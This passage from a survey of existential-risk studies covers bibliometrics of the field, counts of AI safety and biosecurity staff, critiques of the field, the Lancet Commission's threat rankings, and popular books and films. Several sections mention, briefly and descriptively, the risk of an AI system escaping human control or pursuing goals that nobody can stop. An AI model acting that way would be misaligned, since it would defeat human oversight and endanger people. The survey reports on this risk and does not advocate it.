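| Pair of papers | Shared works | Strength of link |
|---|---|---|
| Eruption and nuclear war | Bostrom, crop failures | 1/3 + 1/2 = 0.83 |
| Eruption and AI | Bostrom | 0.33 |
| Nuclear war and AI | Bostrom | 0.33 |

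The two farming papers therefore belong in the same group. If 300 documents cited Bostrom, a shared citation to him would add only 1/300 to the link between two documents, and the grouping would depend on the more specialised references.

Jehn's team set aside documents with few or no links to the others, including roughly half of the original 3,437. They then read titles and abstracts and dropped groups that most team members judged irrelevant. This left 1,105 documents in ten groups: foundations, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. The team also checked the unlinked documents by hand and found some that clearly belonged to the field, including several books and critiques.

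Output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23 percent a year, doubling roughly every three years. It fell in 2020, although scientific output as a whole did not. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers left their usual subjects to work on Covid-19, as many life scientists did. This is plausible, but they did not track what individual authors worked on that year.

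These figures include some irrelevant documents. An earlier bibliography by Gorm Shackelford and colleagues (2020), which used machine learning to help find relevant work, includes only articles that researchers have read and tagged as relevant. According to Jehn's team, this bibliography shows the same overall growth, so stray uses of "existential risk" probably don't explain the trend.

### Research that the search missed

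The more serious problem is that Jehn's survey misses relevant work that uses neither phrase. It leaves out his own model of seaweed farming after a nuclear war, most research on nuclear winter, and most studies of asteroids and collapsing ecosystems.

Jehn's survey therefore shows what people who use the field's terms write about, which can differ greatly from what worries everyone else. When Boyd and Wilson searched the United Nations' digital library for existential dangers, nuclear war accounted for 69 percent of the mentions they found, yet it has no group of its own in the survey.

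Much AI safety research is also missing, because it appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, which academic catalogues don't cover. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jan Kirchner and others, who gathered AI safety research from many sources and found only a small fraction in academic outlets.

### Who writes the papers?

Seth Baum and David Denkenberger have published the most documents in the survey. Many of the other leading authors also work on food security, where a small group writes most of the papers. Jehn, an author of the survey, works for ALLFED, which Denkenberger founded, but the search was mechanical and anyone can inspect the data.

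The most prominent works by citations and the catalogue's relevance score are Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 book he edited with Ćirković, and Ord's *The Precipice*. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these.

Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60 percent of the publications. Authors in Germany, Australia and Canada also wrote a substantial share, and very few authors live outside the rich countries of the OECD. Almost all of the field's conferences have been in Britain or the United States. No single journal covers the whole subject.

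About 75 percent of the authors are men, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Jehn's team used software that guesses a person's sex from their first name, which is crude for individuals but good enough to show an imbalance this large. In food security, about 85 percent of authors are men, while pandemic and biotechnology research is close to evenly split. Some of the imbalance seems to come from the disciplines the field recruits from, such as engineering, computer science and philosophy.

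### Counting people in AI safety

Headcounts usually give full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 for 80,000 Hours, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. He left out people who were still training and those who worked on other harms from AI. His estimate combines three others:

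| Basis of the estimate | Technical research | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's figures, which include some academic computer science | 580 | 100 |
| Stephen McAleese's list of organisations | 267 | 81 |
| **Geometric mean** | **312** | **107** |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. One very high estimate affects it less than it would an ordinary average, which would be 348 for technical research. The two geometric means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400.

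The estimate based on Leech's figures is much higher because it includes the many academics who do some relevant work without belonging to a safety organisation. The other two estimates start from lists of organisations, so they would tend to miss these academics. The estimate based on Leech's figures is also the least certain, with a range of 125 to 1,848 for technical research.

Hilton thought another 800 people might work in supporting roles, but his interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so wide that the figure is hardly an estimate. He spent about two days on the calculation and saw little point in spending longer, since the problem would look neglected whether 300 or 400 people worked on it. Such rough figures are reasonable for career advice but make growth hard to measure. A month earlier, 80,000 Hours had raised its figure from 300 to 400 because it changed its method, not because the field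 had grown. McAleese's 2022 article, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, gives the interval for the older figure as 100 to 1,500.

McAleese's own 2022 estimate was also about 400 people, 300 of whom did technical research. In September 2025 his updated lists contained about 620 people in technical work and 489 in governance, policy and campaigning. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

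The field certainly grew in those three years, but it is hard to say how fast. McAleese estimated earlier growth by assuming that each organisation had always had as many staff as in 2025, which probably makes his new figures for earlier years too high. The governance list includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 15 at the AI Now Institute, which mostly studies the present effects of AI on society. Hilton would have excluded much of that work.

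The lists also contain errors. One research group appears twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff in AI safety, not 10. A Cambridge centre is listed with 25 people, but one of its members thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. Critics pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. The total of 1,100 is a useful rough count of people at known organisations, but it could easily be wrong by several hundred.

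### Do safety teams at AI companies count?

McAleese's lists include about 110 people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, or a tenth of the total. Without them, the count is about 1,000.

McAleese's company figures look low, however. He lists 25 people at OpenAI, while a later tally puts its safety staff at about 200. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, apparently counted about 370 safety staff across the AI companies, or 3.4 percent of their employees. Replacing McAleese's 110 with her 370 would raise the total to about 1,370, with company staff making up 27 percent.

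Much of the difference could come from differing definitions of a safety job. Training a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Companies employ people to study how to control future systems, attack models in search of weaknesses, remove abusive users and write policy. Only some of these people work on existential risk, and outsiders can rarely tell how many.

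Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* gives a second-hand figure of a few thousand people for a still broader group, everyone working on major AI risks. It notes that not all of them are concerned with AI systems that might seek power. The wiki uses software to check its claims, so the figure is best treated as a hint that wider counts exist.

### Biosecurity and the other risks

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who worked on the Oxford extinction-rate study, later became head of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme. In August 2025 he told Wiblin, an interviewer for 80,000 Hours, that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on preventing the worst biological catastrophes. He did not support the figure with a count, but as the main funder of this work he was well placed to know.

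*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a recruitment article on the EA Forum, puts the number of people working on existential biological risks at about 160 but doesn't say who counted them. The article uses the name Coefficient Giving, so it must date from November 2025 or later. The higher figure might equally reflect new hiring or a looser definition of who counts.

Both numbers leave out nearly everyone who works on infectious disease. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* cites an estimate that the world spends around $130 billion on preventing and limiting outbreaks. If only a tenth of that went to salaries of $100,000 a year, it would employ 130,000 people. Some of the people doing this work make a catastrophic pandemic less likely, whatever their job titles are.

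No one seems to have made a comparable count of general existential-risk researchers. Cambridge's centre had more than 15 full-time staff in early 2025, and Baum works alone. With Oxford's institute closed, probably dozens of people are employed to study these risks as a whole, though many academics contribute an occasional paper.

| People counted | Date | Estimate | Range or likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
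| Working directly on existential risk from AI | January 2023 | 400 | 200–1,000 |
| The same, with supporting roles | January 2023 | 1,200 | Very wide, perhaps 200 to over 3,000 |
| At AI safety organisations | September 2025 | 1,100 | About 1,000 without AI companies, 1,370 with Olson's figure for them |
| Working on any major AI risk | About 2025 | A few thousand | Second-hand, with no method available |
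| Working on the worst biological risks | August 2025 | Under 100 | A funder's judgement |
| Working on existential biological risks | Late 2025 or later | 160 | No method given |
| Studying existential risks in general | 2025 | Dozens | A guess from the size of the main centres |

The AI figures are compatible because they use different definitions. The 2023 estimate of 400 leaves out support staff and people whose work bears only indirectly on extinction, whereas the 2025 lists include some of both. In late 2025, probably somewhat fewer than 1,100 people were trying to stop AI from ending humanity. Under any reasonable definition, biosecurity specialists concerned with extinction do not outnumber their counterparts in AI.

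### Jobs, employers and training

About 10 percent of the people on McAleese's 2025 lists work at the large AI companies, 12 percent in government bodies and 17 percent at universities. The rest work mostly for non-profits, with some at small firms. Britain's AI Security Institute is the largest single employer, with an estimated 75 people. Five Chinese organisations account for only about 45 people, partly because the lists are incomplete.

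Technical staff made up 56 percent of the total, down from about three-quarters in 2022. Many study large language models or interpretability, which is the study of how the inner workings of an AI model produce its answers. The governance side grew faster as governments opened AI offices and campaign groups hired. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300.

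Biosecurity needs a different mix of expertise. Snyder-Beattie's plan for surviving an engineered pandemic relies on simple equipment, such as reusable masks that cost about $10 and can be stored for 20 years. In 2025 he was looking for experts in manufacturing and logistics as well as in health. The EA Forum article likewise says that readers don't need a background in biology.

There are no comparable figures for the sex and academic background of staff, so the survey of authors is the best available evidence on both. It is a poor guide to people in AI safety, because many of them never publish in the journals it covers.

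AI safety fellowships could train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice as many as worked in AI safety in 2025. But most of the fellows are young, and the organisations that might hire them are short of experienced researchers to supervise them and struggle to find managers. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants.

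## How have other disciplines received the field, and which of its ideas do they use?

Most people who study existential risk work in another discipline. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute belonged to a philosophy faculty, and computer scientists run Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Climate scientists and geologists study nuclear winter and volcanic eruptions in their own departments. RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments, studies the subject as a matter of public policy.

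Existential-risk researchers often publish in interdisciplinary journals. *Futures*, which covers forecasting and long-range planning, has published special issues on existential risk. Bostrom restated his case in *Global Policy* in 2013, and Boyd and Wilson published their ranking of island refuges in *Risk Analysis*. Papers on a single hazard usually go to a journal in the relevant science, where specialists can check them but other existential-risk researchers may never see them.

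The field has no standard department or degree. Kyoto's school of human survivability comes fairly close, but few universities have tried anything similar. A volcanologist and a moral philosopher share almost no methods, so it is unclear what every student would have to learn. Graduates would also have to apply for jobs in departments that would judge them as volcanologists or philosophers. Donors have mostly paid for research posts lasting a few years, but a teaching department needs permanent ones.

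### Borrowed numbers

Scholars inside and outside the field have criticised its probability estimates. Beard and two colleagues (2020) reviewed the methods used in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* and found that researchers still often cite claims based on poor versions of each method, even when better ones exist.

In his 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, Nicholas Stern assumed that humanity had a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year. He needed the figure to decide how much weight to give future people, and he had not estimated it from evidence. Ten years later, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation extended it over a century, which gives a 9.5 percent chance of extinction (1 − 0.999^100). On that basis, the report said that people were more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in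 a car crash. *The Atlantic* repeated the comparison, then explained in a correction that the underlying extinction rate was only a modelling assumption.

Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, made four suggestions for better practice, including which types of probability to use and how to rank the methods. Better practice would have caught the mistake with Stern's number. But there is no historical record of human extinctions, so even careful estimates will remain partly guesswork.

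### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre criticised the field's values as well as its methods. They wrote in *Democratising Risk* that existing approaches were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm.

Cremer and Kemp call the dominant outlook the Techno-Utopian Approach, a mixture of transhumanism, longtermism and utilitarianism. Researchers who hold it define existential risk by how much future value humanity could lose, so their definition assumes a view of what makes the future good. Cremer and Kemp argue that most people don't share this view, and that it is undemocratic for a field concerned with humanity as a whole to rely on it, especially as the view suits elites who help to create the risks.

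They also thought the outlook could be dangerous. If a permanent failure to develop advanced technology counts as an existential catastrophe, then refusing to build a dangerous technology can itself look like an existential risk. If the stakes are astronomical, almost any emergency measure can seem justified. In 2019 Bostrom had considered whether preventing individuals from destroying civilisation might require worldwide surveillance, with everyone wearing cameras and microphones. He did not recommend this outright, but few other academics would have treated it as a serious option.

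Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to treat how extinction might happen and how bad it would be as separate questions, and to give the public a say in decisions about risk. In an online post announcing their paper, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it. Some of those arguments were about whether donors would stop funding them or their institutes.

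Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the paper, while others replied that it treated a varied group of scholars as a single school. The second group had a point, since Ord's *The Precipice* also appeals to our debts to past generations, and Shulman and Thornley later argued for preventing catastrophes without giving any weight to future people. The paper's objection about technology also fits the transhumanists of 2002 better than today's field, in which many people want to pause or ban some kinds of AI.

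There is some evidence for the claim about public values. Most people in the British survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber disagreed with Parfit about extinction, at least before they were reminded of the long future. It is much less clear that democratic decisions would make humanity safer, since elected governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons. Cremer and Kemp could answer that the American government built the first ones in secret, without asking its voters.

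The paper is now part of the field's own literature. The Cambridge centre's 2024 anthology includes a version by Cremer and Kemp, and in 2023 a group of researchers signed a public statement calling for a wider range of methods and values. Cremer and Kemp were not solely responsible for this change, because the systems wave had begun several years earlier. They had less effect on who holds power in the field, where one grant-maker still supplies most of the money for AI safety.

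### Disasters and international politics

Sundaram notes in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the field has had close links with scientists since its earliest days. Its links with disaster researchers came later. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in *Nature* that disasters owe more to social and economic conditions than to natural forces. An earthquake, for example, kills far more people in a badly built city than in a well-built one. Existential-risk researchers did not develop their own schemes for studying vulnerability until around 2018.

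Existential-risk researchers have since worked more closely with disaster specialists. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) has a co-author from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies.

Scholars of international relations have challenged some of the field's hopes. Many longtermists expect humanity to be safer once it has spread into space. In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney argued that this expansion would make catastrophe more likely. For example, a country that could steer an asteroid away from Earth could also steer one towards it. Colonies might also become rivals with powerful weapons and no common government. This objection is serious because it concerns how states behave, which calculations about the number of stars leave out.

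International relations also uses the word "existential" in its own sense. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described in 1998 how politicians call something an existential threat to justify measures outside normal politics. The thing under threat might be a state, a religion or a currency. A president who calls a neighbouring country an existential threat is usually using the term in this sense and making no claim about the human species.

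### Information hazards

Outsiders sometimes use the field's terms without the ideas behind them, and sometimes the ideas without the terms. Biosecurity offers examples of both.

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, accurate instructions for making a virus more contagious could help an attacker.

The idea was already familiar to officials. In December 2011 a US government advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two papers on bird flu. The researchers had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the following March, and both papers appeared in full.

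Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" and classified the ways information can do harm, and some biologists found the term useful. Kevin Esvelt of MIT used it in the title of a 2018 article in *PLOS Pathogens*, a mainstream microbiology journal. He later helped create SecureDNA, a free service that checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. The service keeps the list encrypted because an attacker could use a public list to choose what to order.

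### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. The curse affects groups in which any member can act alone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a mild virus deadly, and that publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If they publish only when a majority agrees, at least six must make the mistake before the method is published, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000.

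The three philosophers therefore recommended that people in this position talk to one another, vote or defer to the group. But a majority can also silence one person who is right. For example, someone who discovers a dangerous design flaw should probably not wait for six colleagues to agree before warning the public.

In 2018 Gregory Lewis, then at Bostrom's institute, applied the idea to a real experiment in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Canadian virologists had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by post. Two journals turned down their paper before a third accepted it, so the caution of the first two did not prevent its publication.

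The term is much less common outside the field than "information hazard", but other people have reached the same idea. The economist Martin Weitzman wrote in 2015 about "free drivers", countries that could cheaply cool the whole planet without anyone else's consent. American rules published in 2024 required both the researchers' institution and a federal agency to approve the riskiest government-funded experiments on pathogens, so one optimistic laboratory could no longer go ahead alone. President Trump ordered a replacement for the rules in 2025.

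### Differential technological development

Bostrom's proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones has been applied to vaccine research. In 2021 Jonas Sandbrink of Oxford and Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, compared methods for making new vaccines quickly. Some methods use a modified virus to carry the vaccine into the body. People who develop these may learn how to get a virus past existing immunity, which could also help someone design a weapon. RNA vaccines carry much less of this risk. Governments that need vaccines quickly can therefore get them more safely by funding RNA methods first.

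Investors have adopted the idea as "d/acc", the name Vitalik Buterin gave his version in 2023. The "d" stands mainly for defence. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, then ran a programme for founders working on defensive technology.

### "Existential risk" in law and diplomacy

The field's central terms are now common in official documents, but their meanings vary. For its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked people to describe their outlook for the world, and the most pessimistic option was "Stormy: Global catastrophic risks looming". Respondents could choose it without specifying a death toll. Earth scientists tend to use "global catastrophic risk" more precisely. In Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), it refers to the five dangers in the Global Challenges Foundation's latest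 survey.

The US Congress put both terms into law in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. Bostrom's definition also includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, for example under a permanent world dictatorship. Legislators had a practical reason to prefer the narrower definition, because officials can plan for extinction more easily than for lost potential.

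The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and its emergency agency to assess the risks over the next 30 years and improve plans for keeping civilians alive. RAND's assessment, published in October 2024, covered nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, mainly because of human activity. It considered AI both as a danger in itself and as something that could make the other dangers worse.

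The United Nations first learned of many of these ideas from people in the field. Its *Human Development Report* for 2020 included an essay by Ord on existential risk. The following year, in *Our Common Agenda*, Secretary-General António Guterres called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks. In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments declared that they faced "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The pact does not define either kind of risk and is not binding.

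In 2023 the UN's disaster-reduction office published a study, written with staff of the Simon Institute, of which hazards in its catalogue could escalate into global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani's review followed in 2025 and gave disaster officials a guide to the field's definitions, history and methods. Both reviewers work at the Cambridge centre, so the review is better evidence of the field's access to the UN than of independent support for its conclusions.

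### The Lancet Commission

Public health was late to take up the study of existential risks. According to the peer-reviewed article *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, these risks "remain largely outside mainstream public health activities". In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* put two of them at the top of a list of threats to health.

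IHME, a health-statistics institute at the University of Washington, had announced the commission almost four years earlier (IHME, 2022). The commission's first list of threats included pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, but not AI. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, led the work with Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. At the launch in Berlin, Kanem said that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI carried a "non-zero risk of human extinction during this very century" (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

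The commissioners began with hundreds of possible threats. Arab48's *من السمنة إلى الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists their criteria as the size of the expected harm, the data available for modelling it, and whether practical policies could reduce it. The commissioners sorted the threats into a four-level pyramid. The top level holds the two that could cause extinction by 2100, and the second holds 15 "major catastrophic" threats. For each of those 15, better policy could save more than a billion healthy years of life, about twice the number lost to Covid-19.

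The commission left out heart disease and some cancers, although they kill millions, because they already attract plenty of money and political attention. According to Portfolio's Hungarian account, *A mesterséges intelligenciától a néma gyilkosokig* (2026), the commission excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely in the next 75 years. It added that nobody could do anything about a supervolcano with present technology. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, explains that "mirror life", synthetic organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones, was too speculative to count as a separate threat, though the commission did mention that people might create it with the help of AI.

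### Counting healthy years

The commission measured every threat in disability-adjusted life-years, a standard unit in public health. One unit is a year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. For each threat, the commission compared a plausible worst future with a plausible best one and counted the difference as the loss that policy could prevent. For events that may never happen, it multiplied the harm by the probability.

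Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear war would deprive humanity of 450 billion healthy years and that good policy could make it two percentage points less likely. The avoidable loss would be 9 billion years, close to the commission's figure. The commission's estimate of 133 million avoidable deaths from nuclear conflict is also a probability-weighted average, and an actual war on the scale it fears would kill many times more people.

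| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, billion healthy years |
|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 |
| Conventional war | 7.71 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |
| Collapse of international health aid | 1.50 |

The figures can't be added together, because one person can suffer from several threats at once. They also vary in what they include. The figure for climate change compares warming of 4.4°C with warming of 1.8°C and counts mainly heat and air pollution. It leaves out mass migration, drought, rising seas and war because the commission found no reliable way to model them. These are the indirect effects that most worry researchers in the systems wave. The commission acknowledges that the true harm could be much greater and that,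 after 2100, climate change might become an extinction threat by itself.

Nuclear conflict is in the top level because a nuclear winter could cause famine. The commission noted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. It expects sub-Saharan Africa to suffer nearly a third of the avoidable deaths, although no country there has nuclear weapons. The region's population is young, and its food supply is fragile.

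### Where the AI figures came from

According to Portfolio, the commission considered AI-designed biological weapons, attacks on essential services such as hospitals and banks, and an AI system that escapes human control. The label "malicious use of AI" is misleading for the last case, because the harm could come from the system's own goals, without any malicious person.

The commission also found that ordinary policy could do little to prevent a loss of control over AI. This seems inconsistent with its criteria, since it had rejected supervolcanoes partly because nobody could influence them. It could reasonably answer that governments can stop companies from building an AI system but can't stop a volcano from erupting.

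There is no record of past AI catastrophes to build a model from, so the commission took its probabilities from a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Anderson reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 subject experts took part.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
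| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 0.4 percent chance of extinction means 32 million expected deaths, and a 3 percent chance means 240 million, so AI's place in the table depends heavily on which group's forecast one accepts. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes the commission as saying the forecasts show "wide divergence". The obesity figure, by contrast, is based on data about illnesses that doctors see every day.

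The commission adopted existential-risk studies' distinction between extinction and other disasters. Parfit drew that distinction because extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, but the commission's count stops in 2100 and gives no weight to people who would have been born later. By this measure, obesity is about two and a half times as important as nuclear war. According to an accompanying editorial in *The Lancet*, the aim was to prompt action on all 17 threats, not to rank them.

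The forecasts were also four years old when the report appeared and predated the release of ChatGPT. The commission wants a permanent monitor to keep such estimates up to date.

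## How did books and films bring existential risk to the public?

Few people outside the field read its papers, but several books and films about threats to humanity's future have reached a mass audience. Jonathan Schell's bestseller on nuclear war appeared twenty years before Bostrom defined existential risk. In 2025, one online video about AI drew millions of views. Experiments suggest that such works make people more worried, at least for a few minutes. There is much less evidence that they change what people want governments to do.

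### Schell and *The Day After*

Schell, a staff writer at the *New Yorker*, published *The Fate of the Earth* in the magazine in February 1982 and as a book that spring. He argued that a full-scale nuclear war might kill everyone, for example by destroying much of the ozone layer. He admitted that nobody could be sure of this, but thought people had no right to gamble with extinction and should therefore treat the possibility as a certainty. Like Parfit two years later, he saw the loss of all future generations as a harm separate from the deaths of the living. He wanted nations to give up their weapons and their sovereignty, but left others to work out how.

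Schell's magazine articles made his book famous before it went on sale. Two weeks before publication, Time's *The Fate of the Earth* called it a "highbrow blockbuster" that was "powerful but flawed". The book spent 18 weeks on the *New York Times* list and peaked at number three, according to an unofficial record, Bestseller Archive's *The Fate of the Earth*. In 1993 two Russian politicians told Schell that the Soviet Central Committee had printed a hundred numbered, top-secret copies for senior officials, according to Global Governance Forum's *Jonathan Schell*. The story is second-hand and does not show that any of those officials changed their minds.

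In November 1983, three weeks after Carl Sagan's article on nuclear winter, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched it. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, as governments were closing shops to slow Covid-19. Ord argues in it that humanity has been in unusual danger since 1945 because its power has grown faster than its wisdom. In AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), he said that many people, if asked, would say the long-term future matters as much as the present, but don't act that way. The launch interview, 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, lasted more than three hours.

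The part of the book journalists have quoted most is a table of Ord's estimates of the chance that each danger will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Danger | Chance |
|---|---|
| Exploding star | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1 million |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, and other damage to the environment | 1 in 1,000 each |
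| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| **Any of these** | **1 in 6** |

Ord thought the chance of a nuclear war was much higher than 1 in 1,000, but he expected that survivors would probably rebuild, so most such wars would not be existential catastrophes.

If the dangers are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is about 0.9 × (29/30)² × 0.98 × 0.999³, or 82 percent. That leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, close to Ord's 1 in 6.

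Ord presented the numbers as his best guesses. "Their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. He added that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. AI might therefore pose a risk of 1 in 30 and engineered pandemics 1 in 10, which would reverse their order. But the highest figure for nuclear war (about 1 in 330) would still be below the lowest for engineered pandemics (1 in 90).

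Ord also assumed in his estimates that people will respond to the dangers. He compared humanity's course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and said he expected us to remove one before pulling the trigger.

Nobody can test a number like this the way they would test a weather forecast. If a forecaster gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about a sixth of them, but this century will happen only once. The table is more useful as a ranking, although readers may still rely on the numbers.

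Readers may also draw the opposite lesson from the one Ord intended. In September 2026 Broad and Metz wrote in the *New York Times* that scientists rated the threat of a pandemic wiping out most human life as "low, if not zero". Their example was Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which he had considered alarmingly high.

### *What We Owe the Future*

William MacAskill argued for longtermism to a general audience in August 2022. He wrote about extinction and the danger that bad values might become permanent, perhaps because a dictatorship controlled advanced AI. His main historical example was the abolition of slavery. He argued that it was not inevitable, and that campaigners had changed the values of later generations.

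The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* hardcover non-fiction list, with a dagger beside the title to show that some shops had reported bulk orders. A member of the launch team said organisers had bought copies for events and student reading groups. They had also encouraged early orders to persuade the publisher to print more copies than it would for a typical philosophy book, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had run short at its launch. The team member said bulk orders made up a minority of sales, which a reader pointed out could mean anything from 1 percent to nearly half.

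Oliver Burkeman praised William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) in the *Guardian*, and Elon Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy". Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, was more critical in the *Boston Review*. Like Narveson before him, he doubted that adding happy people to the world makes it better. The endorsements made longtermism famous just before FTX collapsed in November. Because MacAskill had advised FTX's Future Fund, much of the later coverage was about the scandal.

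### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claimed that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Engineers make an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and they do not know what the numbers mean. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted", and conclude from this that engineers cannot choose the goals these systems will have. They warn, much as Bostrom did in *Superintelligence*, of a machine with strange goals that nobody can stop.

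This is a much stronger claim than Ord's 1 in 10, though his figure accounts for the chance that nobody builds such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an international halt, with inspectors monitoring any group of more than eight of the most powerful chips.

Their employer, MIRI, ran a publicity campaign for the book. People who ordered early could attend online events with the two men, and volunteers competed to design advertisements. The economist Ben Bernanke, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon were among those who endorsed the book. According to MIRI (2025), interviews with the two men drew millions of views, but producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

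*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached number seven on the *New York Times* combined print and e-book bestseller list and number eight in hardcover, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. MIRI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it was out in Spanish, Italian and Bulgarian, with Dutch, Brazilian Portuguese and Japanese editions due within weeks. The *New Yorker* and the *Guardian* put it among the best books of 2025. Other reviewers dismissed it. Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, a magazine with roots in effective altruism, complained that the argument still depended on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the authors hardly defended.

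### From cinemas to YouTube

MIRI hoped a documentary would do as much as the book. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. Its co-director, Daniel Roher, asks AI researchers and company heads what kind of world his first child will live in. According to Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the project began in 2023, when two men from Silicon Valley contacted Daniel Kwan, one of the film's producers. Kwan's film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* had won seven Oscars the week before.

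MIRI had no part in making *The AI Doc*, though its staff appear in it. MIRI asked supporters to buy tickets and suggested that some might book whole cinemas, possibly with its financial help. Even so, the film made $646,020 from 786 cinemas in its opening weekend, or $822 per cinema, according to The Numbers. It took $1.27 million in two weeks, which at about $12 a ticket is roughly 100,000 people, though more could watch at home from mid-April. One critic praised the film for starting a conversation, while Screen Daily's reviewer thought it lacked "any real perspective or inquisitiveness".

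Online videos have reached many more people for less money.

| Film or channel | Audience | Cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | About 100,000 American cinema-goers | No figure | Focus Features distributed it |
| 80,000 Hours' video on *AI 2027* (2025) | 8.9 million views | $160,000 | 80,000 Hours |
| 80,000 Hours' video on "MechaHitler" (2025) | 2.7 million views | $174,000 | 80,000 Hours |
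| *Writing Doom*, a short film (2024) | 507,000 views | No figure | Its director, who later won a $20,000 prize |
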